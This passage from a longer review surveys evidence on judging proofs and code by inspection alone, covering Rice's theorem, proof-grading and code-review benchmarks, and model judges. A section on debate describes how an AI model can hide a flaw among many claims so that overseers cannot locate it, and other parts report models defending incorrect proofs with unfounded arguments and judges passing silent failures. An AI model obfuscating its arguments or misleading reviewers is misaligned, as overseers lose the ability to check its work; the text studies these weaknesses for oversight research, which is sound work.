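In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. The theorem applies only to what programs do, so a procedure can still easily check how they are written, such as whether a program's text contains the word "if".

No tool can always determine whether a program prints "done". If one could, it could also determine whether any given program finishes. Someone would only have to remove the program's own printing and add a last line that prints "done". The new program would then print "done" exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can determine this for every program.

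Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a reader can still judge many programs correctly and answer "I don't know" for the rest. For example, a reader can tell that a program consisting only of `print("done")` prints "done". A cautious reviewer can also reject every program whose behaviour they cannot confirm, which avoids false acceptances but also turns down some good programs.

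The theorem doesn't show that running a program is better than reading it, either. A program that is still running after an hour may finish a minute later or never. Tests cover only some inputs, whereas a reader can sometimes prove that a program works for all of them. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who expect inspection-only review to work often argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, explain the intuition that an author has to search through many possible approaches, whereas a reviewer can concentrate on one concrete attempt. The argument assumes that the reviewer has the necessary facts, that testing the attempt takes less work than the search did, and that the reviewer can test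 it correctly, all of which are true of Cole's factors.

Reading a delivery route is not enough to judge a claim that it is the shortest round trip through 50 towns. A reader can add up the distances to confirm the route's length, but there are about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips, and the route itself provides no evidence that the others are longer. Good algorithms can rule out most of them without listing them, but a reader who runs one is solving the original problem again.

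A written proof gives an argument for each step, but a reviewer still has to search for mistakes. Nie and colleagues therefore separate finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real. They tested a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, on proofs for research problems. Its AUC was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether one suggested error invalidated a proof. The two figures cover different sets of items, so part of the gap may come from suggested errors that were easy to dismiss.

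*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested models on published economics papers. The models at first endorsed incorrect proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. Once a person pointed out where a proof might go wrong, they could follow the reasoning and do the algebra. This is good evidence that checking a suspected flaw is easier than finding it, but a reviewer usually has to do both.

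### Flaws that nobody can locate

Sometimes an argument certainly contains a flaw that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses this *obfuscated arguments* problem in debates between AI models. One model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent challenges a claim that seems false. The first model can choose the claims so that only one is false and neither model can feasibly determine which one.

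Suppose a model produces an argument that a number is prime when it is really the product of two enormous primes. The argument divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges, with a separate claim that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. But each range is far too large to search, so the opponent can only guess which claim is false. A reader could be 99.9999% sure of each claim and still be wrong about the conclusion.

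The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. A reader can then reject an argument that the number is prime without knowing which claim in it is false, though most long arguments have no such test.

The 2025 paper proposes a remedy called prover-estimator debate. The opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without having to identify the false one, and the first model then has to challenge one of the estimates. If the first model can't tell those estimates from correct ones, it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. The analysis concerns idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well people could judge such a debate.

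### How well people and models grade proofs

Mathematics is a good field for measuring how well reviewers judge by inspection alone, because they judge ordinary written proofs just by reading them. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on chance, and the text should contain most of what the reader needs to judge it.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 expert judges mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from school-level competitions. A second judge also graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed with the first on 90.4% of them. If the judges' mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

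The researchers then gave 292 of the proofs to models. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts, which made it about as accurate as a second human judge. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were correct. Three of four models were also less accurate on their own proofs than on other models' proofs, which is a problem for having a model review its own work.

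Results were less encouraging on university-level problems. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for 272 problems and passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of seven AI judges, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to this pass rate, with 72.2%, but it approved 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. As a result, about 18% of the proofs it approved were flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still approved 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick approved 74.8%.

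More specific grading instructions hardly changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts. Many flawed proofs in this study had only one or two subtle gaps, which may help explain why the judges did worse here than on the competition proofs. Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

Assigning partial credit is harder still. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted mistakes in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76. All 14 models scored below 0.70 even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. A reviewer of a new result normally has no correct solution to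 compare it with.

Average grades can make an AI judge look more reliable than it is. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. Its average grades for each model correlated strongly with the experts' averages, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But a grader that is too generous to one proof and too strict with the next can still get the average right. The paper recommends keeping human checks for individual grades.

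Cheaper models can sometimes judge proofs too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found small open models up to about 10% less accurate than leading ones, and up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Combining several verdicts helps, but the benefit depends on the voting rule. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring a unanimous vote to approve a proof made approvals more trustworthy, while requiring only a majority let more of the correct proofs through.

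Research papers are the hardest case. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored the severity of errors in 17 proofs that conference reviewers had criticised and 13 that they had described as correct. Its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.81, though 30 proofs is a small sample. Research proofs also rely on theorems from elsewhere, so judging them can still require facts outside the text. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that some flawed proofs were rigorous except for false mathematical statements that were unfamiliar to the model.

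Nie and colleagues measured how many invalid proofs a reviewer can reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. On 94 proofs for research problems, with gpt-oss-120b, taking 16 votes on each whole proof rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones. Their system, OSVerify, first looked for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it, then judged each one separately. It rejected 58.0% of the invalid proofs.

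The researchers had chosen weak models to imitate problems beyond a reviewer's ability. With stronger models, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in each that OpenAI's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify and wrote the proof with two colleagues, reports that the error affected three places in the draft. These cases do not show how many errors OSVerify misses.

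### Learning to judge from labelled steps

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested whether a model learns to judge solutions better from labels on each step or from final answers alone (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). People who knew the right final answers labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to maths problems, stopping at the first mistake in each. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right.

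Each reward model then picked the best of 1,860 solutions for each of 500 new problems. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. Choosing the most common answer was right for 69.6%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using labels from the large step-trained model instead of from people. Training on step labels again worked better, which they think is because step labels show where a solution goes wrong. Training on final answers can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the smaller amount of feedback in the earlier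 study.

The experiment in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) did not test whether a model would learn to exploit the step grades, because the researchers never used them to train the model that wrote the solutions. They measured success by final answers, not by whether the chosen solutions were sound. OpenAI acknowledged that the result might not hold in other fields.

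In later work, Dekoninck and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the right answer without a valid proof. When the researchers required both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8%, but that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. They also found that a good judge can be trained without labels on individual steps. Training a small model on human verdicts about whole proofs raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%, although the test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs.

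When o4-mini chose among eight of its own proofs for each problem, judging each one separately raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and comparing them in pairs raised it to 47%. Nie and colleagues trained their model to judge suggested errors, using labels from another copy of the model that could see the reference answer. This training raised the share of invalid proofs the model rejected on the research problems from 58.0% to 62.3%, without new human labels on every step.

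### What to look for in other tasks

If the obstacles in this section matter in practice, reviewers should do worse on tasks where:

- the verdict depends on facts that the reviewer cannot look up;
- the reviewer has to trace many steps, and one slip can change the verdict;
- chance has a large effect on the result;
- the proposal is too long to read carefully;
- the author claims that something never happens, or that nothing better exists, without supplying a certificate;
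- a flaw could be anywhere, and nobody has suggested where to look.

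## People judging code by reading

Code can be hard to judge by reading because it relies on libraries and services outside the text, and because a reader may have to trace many steps. How much this matters depends on whether the reviewer is checking that the code runs, that it does what someone asked for, or that it is well designed. The Django date fix crashed. The patch to `escape()` ran, but it left out a change that `urlize()` needed. Other patches run and do the job, but maintainers reject them because the code is wordy or hard to follow.

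### Whether the code will run

*SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write programs that call web services, such as a weather service. Such a program needs the right host (the server's address), endpoint (the path on that server, such as `/current`) and method (the type of request, such as fetching or sending data). The researchers ran each program with a fake network library that recorded the request without sending it, then compared the request's host, endpoint and method with those of the intended service.

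Two people also scored 100 of the programs. Their judgments of whether a program could run successfully matched the automatic result 55% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.05. The two people agreed closely with each other, so a second reader would have made the verdicts look more reliable without making them much more accurate.

The same people did far better on narrower questions. Their agreement with the automatic check, measured by kappa, was 0.96 for the host, 0.86 for the endpoint and 1.00 for the method. When the researchers combined these answers into a single verdict on whether all three were right, kappa was 0.90. A reader can spot a wrong address by comparing it with a known correct one, even though a request to the wrong address looks much like a request to the right one.

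The figure of 0.05 may understate how well people judged the programs. The benchmark's main measure counts a program as successful only if it calls the intended service, but a program that calls a different service may still run. When Wang and colleagues sent some real requests, five of nine that had failed this measure got a successful response. If the researchers used this measure to mark the broad question, some of the "wrong" answers were right as the question was worded. Narrow questions didn't always produce close agreement either. Kappa between people's answers and the automatic check was 0.32 on whether a program handled errors.

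### Whether it does what someone asked for

An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition that should be true and stops the program with an error if it is false. An assertion about a function's result can briefly describe what the function should do. Some researchers have proposed that people review these assertions instead of all the code, which works only if people can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

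*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion that a language model had written. They could assume the function was correct, and had to say whether the assertion described it correctly.

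One function takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With `ret` standing for the result, this assertion is correct:

`assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))`

It requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without duplicates. It isn't complete, because an empty result would always pass, but it never rejects a right answer. The next assertion does:

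`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

The incorrect assertion goes through the first list and keeps the values that are also in the second. Its last condition appears to remove duplicates, but it counts how often a value occurs in the result, not in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion builds [1, 1], so it finds a mismatch and stops a working program. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one.

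Across all 26 functions, participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by only about 1.4. If 70% of all assertions were correct, about 77% of the approved ones would be.

Part of the gap comes from participants' general tendency to call assertions correct. They saw about as many incorrect assertions as correct ones, but judged roughly 62% of all assertions correct. This tendency raises accuracy on correct assertions and lowers it on incorrect ones. The pattern varied by function. For one about matching parentheses, only 18% recognised the correct assertion, while 82% caught the incorrect one.

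Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so it would not have helped identify which verdicts to recheck. Those who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it. Programming experience, Python skill and use of AI tools did not predict accuracy.

Kaufman and colleagues showed people assertions with an accurate comment in plain English, a faulty comment or no comment. Accurate comments brought no significant improvement, although the researchers had expected explanations to help and people spent about 20 seconds longer on those assertions than on ones without comments. Accuracy fell from 62.7% without a comment to 54.3% with a comment that left out one of the assertion's requirements, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25.

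The functions were short, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

### How readers miss a wrong assertion

To find out how people reached their verdicts, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Participants often compared each part of the assertion with the description, which worked well when a requirement was missing. For example, one assertion did not check that its inputs were whole numbers, and 75% of participants in the main experiment had caught that. The wrong assertion about shared elements is harder to catch this way because it seems to have a part for every requirement.

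An example such as [1, 1, 2] would expose the error. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants judged an assertion incorrect, they had worked through a counterexample. But in 14 of those 18 cases they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it, and a reader who suspects nothing has little reason to look for a counterexample.

Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, since people may have resorted to it for the hardest assertions.

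Readers can also mistake what code should do for what it does. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave AI-written functions to 32 students who had taken one programming course. The students first used a description of the task to predict the correct outputs for three inputs, then predicted what the code would return. They got all three right in 59% of tasks from the description, but in only 32.5% from the code.

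The 32 students did worse when the code had bugs, even though the researchers had reminded them that it might. Twenty-nine of them, at least once, gave the output they expected from the description when the code returned something else. Many of the students didn't know the Python features involved, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well professionals would do.

### Whether it is well designed

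Much of what reviewers do concerns design. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, cite earlier work in which only about 15% of the changes from code review affected what the program did. Most of the rest concerned its structure or documentation.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a reviewer can often comment on names or readability after seeing only the changed lines, but must understand how the whole change behaves to find a functional fault. The paper cites a study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved code. Useful comments on style are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has checked whether the code works.

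People's accuracy in judging design is harder to measure, because running the code doesn't show whether a design is good. The best available standard is usually another reviewer's opinion, and METR's maintainers often disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions.

### Reading compared with testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) compared code reading with testing. In the study, 42 students and 32 professional programmers looked for faults in small programs. The professionals worked at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and averaged ten years' experience.

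Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. They ran nothing.
- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification without seeing the code.
- In structural testing, they read the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. They saw the specification only afterwards, when they checked the results.

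The professionals' three programs contained seven, nine and twelve faults. These were their average results:

| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Among the professionals, reading did best on both measures, even though they mostly used functional testing in their jobs. Reading had no such advantage among the students. In one student group, reading and functional testing found similar numbers of faults and structural testing found fewer. In the other, the methods did not differ significantly.

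The methods also caught different faults. Reading found the most *interface faults*, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. For example, a database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a valid record with that key and everything after it. Functional testing found the most *control faults*, which send the program down the wrong path. For example, the same program replaced the old record when someone tried to add a record whose key already existed, instead of rejecting the new one. Reading and functional testing both found more faults of omission, where the programmer left something out, than structural testing did.

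Running a program didn't guarantee that people would notice its faults. The testers' inputs exposed about 68% of the faults on average, but the testers noticed only about 70% of those. The professionals also overestimated their success, thinking they had found about 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. Still, readers had a fairly good idea of which of their reviews had gone well. Their estimates correlated at 0.79 with the share of faults they had found, while functional testers' estimates showed no correlation.

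Testing did better than reading in later experiments with students. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports eight runs of the comparison at four universities, and six of these runs included reading. Average effectiveness was 47% for reading and 78 to 79% for the two kinds of testing.

However, a reader had to report the fault, while a tester only had to write a test that exposed it. If these students had noticed only 70% of the visible failures, as Basili and Selby's testers did, testing would have found about 55% of the faults, and the gap with reading would have been much smaller. The results for reading also depended heavily on the program. On one of the three programs, reading did only slightly worse than testing.

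### Why AI-written patches may be different

These experiments used complete programs of roughly 145 to 365 lines, each with a written specification. Someone reviewing an AI-written patch often sees only a small part of a large project, and the fault may lie in how the patch affects the rest. The faults in the experiments were typical of human programmers, and AI systems may introduce different ones.

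Testing has also usually begun before the reviewer sees the patch. Most of the failed patches that Lin and colleagues studied had passed the agent's own checks. Reviewers of such patches are mainly looking for faults that those checks missed, and the older experiments didn't measure how well people find such faults.

Reviewers may also read much faster today. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program, or about 80 lines an hour. At that pace, a 1,000-line patch would take about 12 hours. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners at most ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines, so reading a whole file required a pace more than five times as fast.

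In one experiment, researchers tested whether people read code more carefully when they think AI wrote it. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and tracked participants' eye movements. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

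Evidence is mixed on whether experienced reviewers judge code better. The eight most experienced NASA and Computer Sciences professionals found an average of 5.0 faults per program, compared with 4.2 and 3.9 for the two less experienced groups. Experience made no detectable difference in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Experience may matter more for understanding a whole program than for judging one assertion.

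### Narrower questions, stated requirements and smaller changes

The results for web services suggest asking reviewers about specific properties, and *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. The participants reviewed a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information, and weak encryption. Those told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the change.

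The code in that experiment was written by humans, but it would be just as easy to give the same instruction for an AI-written patch. However, somebody has to know what to ask about, and a reviewer who concentrates on security may pay less attention to other faults.

A reviewer also needs to know what the code is supposed to do. Khojah and colleagues showed participants the prompt that had supposedly produced each labelled passage, and 14 of the 32 used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. In a very small test of AI reviewers, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that detection rates for bugs that depended on specialised rules ranged from 0 to 100% when the reviewers had no specification.

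A requirement describes what the person who asked for the code wanted, whereas the comments that did not help in the assertion experiment described what the assertion checked, sometimes wrongly. An AI system's summary of its own patch is more like those comments, so it is a poor substitute for the original request.

The case for smaller changes is based less on direct experiments. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, mixing unrelated work in one change makes faults easier to miss. Splitting such a change gives the reviewer less to follow at once.

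But a small change can still have a fault that the changed lines don't show, as the patch to `escape()` did.

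## Models judging code by reading

An AI model can search a whole code base in minutes, so it may catch faults that the changed lines don't show. However, it still has to work out, from reading alone, what the code will do.

### Programs that run but do the wrong thing

Suppose a trader asks for a program that buys an asset and sells it if the price falls 2% below the purchase price, a level traders call a stop. If the program buys at $100, the stop should stay at $98. A faulty program might instead reset the stop every 15 minutes to 2% below the latest price. If the price falls by $1 before each reset, the stop falls from $98 to $97.02 to $96.04, and the program doesn't sell when the price reaches $98.

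This is a *silent failure*, code that runs without error but does not do what the user asked for. It is different from code written for the wrong task, such as a program that buys on the wrong signal, which a reviewer can easily notice by comparing the code with the request. The program with the moving stop has a purchase, a stop and the 2% figure, so it seems to cover the whole request.

In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) tested whether a model could spot silent failures by reading code. They generated reference trading programs, and one model rewrote each one as an informal request. Other models then wrote code from the requests. The researchers ran each new program and its reference on the same two years of bitcoin prices, and compared their positions every 15 minutes whenever either program was in the market. A program that ran but matched its reference less than 90% of that time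 counted as a silent failure.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, with its reasoning mode off and its temperature at 0, which makes answers vary less. The researchers took the prompt unchanged from QuantCode-Bench, another benchmark for trading code. The judge saw the request and the new program, but not the reference. It approved all 55 silent failures by Claude Opus 5.5 and all 120 it judged by GPT-5.4-mini, though the budget ran out before it could judge another 26 GPT-5.4-mini programs. It also approved all 188 programs that matched their references, so its verdicts did not help separate working programs from silent failures. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers paired with a request for a different task.

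Wang and colleagues did not try a stronger judge, so current models might catch many of these failures. The result still casts doubt on scores from QuantCode-Bench, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 as its default judge. Some requests may also have been ambiguous, so a program could differ from its reference and still fit a reasonable reading of the request.

### Tracing a program without running it

To notice the moving stop, a judge has to follow its value from one step to the next. The same skill is needed to predict what this five-line program prints:

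```python
total = 0
for n in [3, 8, 5]:
    if n > total:
        total = total + n
print(total)
```

A hasty reader might think that it adds up the list and prints 16. Tracing it gives a different answer:

| n | Is n greater than total? | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes, 3 > 0 | 3 |
| 8 | Yes, 8 > 3 | 11 |
| 5 | No, 5 < 11 | 11 |

The program prints 11. A model can trace it the same way by writing down intermediate values in its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning off, it has to answer directly.

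*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what code will do, using 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models could not run code or use other tools. On inputs that led to short runs, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output correctly in 93.0% of cases with high reasoning and 46.2% with reasoning at its minimum. The judge of the trading programs may therefore have done badly partly because its reasoning was turned off.

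GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with high reasoning fell to 77.0% when the same programs received inputs that made them run longer. It was 65.5% when the model had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop, and 63.5% when it had to give them just after the loop ended.

A model that answers correctly may not have traced every step. One program reads a string of zeros and ones, updates two counters after each character and adds one of the counters to a total. The long input repeats "01" 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. After *k* repetitions of "01", the total is always *k* × (*k* + 1), so a model that notices this pattern can calculate 501 × 502 = 251,502 without tracing the loop. The longer inputs also changed the numbers and the paths through the code, so length alone may not explain the fall in accuracy.

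Some real code is much harder to trace. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 predictions right on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and the other models got none right. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) tested the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,050 prediction tasks in 14 programming languages, and the model got 5.6% exactly right.

A reviewer can sometimes find a bug without predicting the code's exact output. Two years of 15-minute prices make about 70,000 steps, but tracing two or three is enough to show that the stop moves when it shouldn't. The reviewer still has to think of checking the stop over those steps, and being skilled at tracing doesn't guarantee that they will.

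A model that gets better at predicting what code will output may not get better at other coding tasks. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment at Meta in which training on records of programs running raised a small model's accuracy at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its success rate at fixing real bugs hardly changed (18.6% before, 18.4% after).

### Reading across a repository

Tracing one function in a real project often means looking up others in different files. Ugare and Chandra's procedure, which the model used to find Django's own `format` function, gives the model a form to fill in. The model has to state what each of two patches changes, then trace whether each relevant test would pass with each patch. If it concludes that the patches behave differently, it must name a test that shows this.

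The researchers used the form on 200 AI-written patches, half of them correct. The model had to say whether each patch would give the same test results as the developers' own fix. These were the shares of correct verdicts:

| What the model could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report and the two patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
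| Search the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search the repository and fill in the form | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Searching alone hardly helped Opus. Most of its gain came with the form, which also roughly doubled the number of steps Opus took. An ordinary reviewer would find the task harder, because the model could compare the patch with a known correct fix, which doesn't exist for a new bug, and could read the tests that would decide whether the patch was right.

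Even with the form, Opus sometimes assumed what a function did instead of tracing its code. When the source code of an outside library wasn't available, it guessed what the library's functions did from their names. In other cases, it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference would not affect the tests.

Finding a fault was harder than comparing two patches. For 90 bugs in Java projects, Opus received a failing test and had to locate the faulty code without running anything. With a form, its five best guesses covered every faulty location for 47.8% of the bugs, compared with 43.3% without one.

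The form still leaves the final verdict to the model. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) proposes a stricter approach that uses fixed rules to determine whether the evidence supports a verdict.

### Where model judges go wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models, all now old, judge 2,686 Java and Python functions. The models saw only a description of the task and the function to assess. GPT-4-turbo, the best of them, approved 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones in Java, and 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones in Python. Its approval therefore multiplied the odds that a function was correct by only about 1.4 in Java and 1.3 in Python, similar to the results for the programmers who judged assertions.

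The models also seemed to favour code written by models. For each code author, the researchers subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judges approved. For Java, the eight judges overrated model-written functions by 0.32 to 0.42 on average and underrated human-written ones by 0.37.

However, the researchers had kept only human-written functions that passed their tests, so the judges could underrate these but never overrate them. In a better comparison, using only correct code, GPT-4-turbo approved 53% of the human-written Java functions and 72% of all Java functions. This suggests a bias against human-written code, though task difficulty may explain part of the gap, because the human-written functions covered every task, whereas the models probably succeeded more often on the easy ones.

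Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of the judges' mistakes by hand. They attributed 37% of the false acceptances to bugs the judge had missed and 32% to missing context, such as other code that a correct function would need to use. Another 27% came from ambiguous requirements, and the researchers did not consider these mistakes real failures by the judge. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was a judge criticising code that wasn't there or asking for a feature that was already present.

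When the researchers planted small bugs in functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly approved, it rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. But it also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless changes, such as renaming a variable. Some of its success with the planted bugs may therefore reflect a tendency to reject altered code.

Accuracy can be misleading for models too. In *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3 Opus read patches and tests and predicted whether each test would pass. It was right 84.8% of the time, but about 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting a pass would have been about as accurate.

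### Reading the same code again

*Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) found that the same model judge could give identical code different verdicts in separate calls. One response is to have a model read the code several times and flag it if any reading finds a serious fault.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra review short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the tests Haiku had been shown but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both sets. Terra read each function with its specification and the visible tests, without running anything.

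One reading flagged 10.7% of the wrong functions on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the wrong functions but also 16.0% of the correct ones, counting a function as flagged if at least one reading flagged it. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points to the share of wrong functions flagged, so more readings would probably have found more. Between the second and eighth readings, the share of correct functions flagged rose by about 0.6 points for each one-point rise in the share of wrong functions flagged.

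| Model and number of readings | Wrong functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Three models combined, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with an added instruction, 8 readings | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |

The added instruction was to look for what the visible tests did not cover. In a separate comparison with one reading each, it raised the number of wrong functions flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. It also outperformed combining three models, at about the same rate of false alarms.

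A wrong function counted as caught if the model raised any serious objection, even one unrelated to the real fault. When Claude Haiku revised its code after one audit, the share of functions that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the instruction than without it, a difference that chance could explain.

The results also depended on which findings counted as objections. When Dong counted only serious findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged just 4 of the 110 wrong functions. When minor findings counted too, it flagged 59.1% of the wrong functions, but also 34.0% of the correct ones.

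In 20 readings, three models never flagged 57 of the 110 wrong functions. After 40 readings, with more models and the added instruction, 32 were still unflagged. For 44 of the original 57, two AI raters agreed that the specification did not determine the behavior the hidden tests required. No person checked these ratings. In some readings, models flagged other functions whose specifications had the same problem.

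*The Specification as Quality Gate* gives an example of how an incomplete specification can lead a model to miss a bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, but its specification did not name the right one. In all five reviews, the model declared the function correct and raised an unrelated concern about sorting.

Some objections to "correct" functions might point to real bugs that the hidden tests missed. To check this, Dong reread the 150 correct functions, which produced objections to 20. Where an objection named a valid input, Dong ran the function and a reference solution on it. The outputs differed for 2 functions and matched for 9. The objections to the other 9 gave no valid input.

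### Reviewers that can run code

Dong also compared reading code with running it as ways to check reports of scientific results. In 25 cases, the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong number. GPT-5.6 Terra read the program and its inputs and flagged 23 of these cases, usually by calculating the right number itself, though two of the 23 objections rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning the programs caught 70 of the 74 faults in the full set, which also included reports that contradicted their own files. It missed four where the correct and reported numbers were both so close to zero that the comparison treated them as equal. The results were single numbers or short lists, so this was a favourable test for reading.

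*CyberDual* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of one kind of planted defect when it ran nothing and 94% when it ran code. Running code may not have caused the whole difference, because a reviewer who already suspects a fault is more likely to test for it. Some faults may also be especially hard to find by reading the code. The four review agents in *CR-Bench* (2026) found none of the memory defects, which developers usually diagnose by watching a program run.

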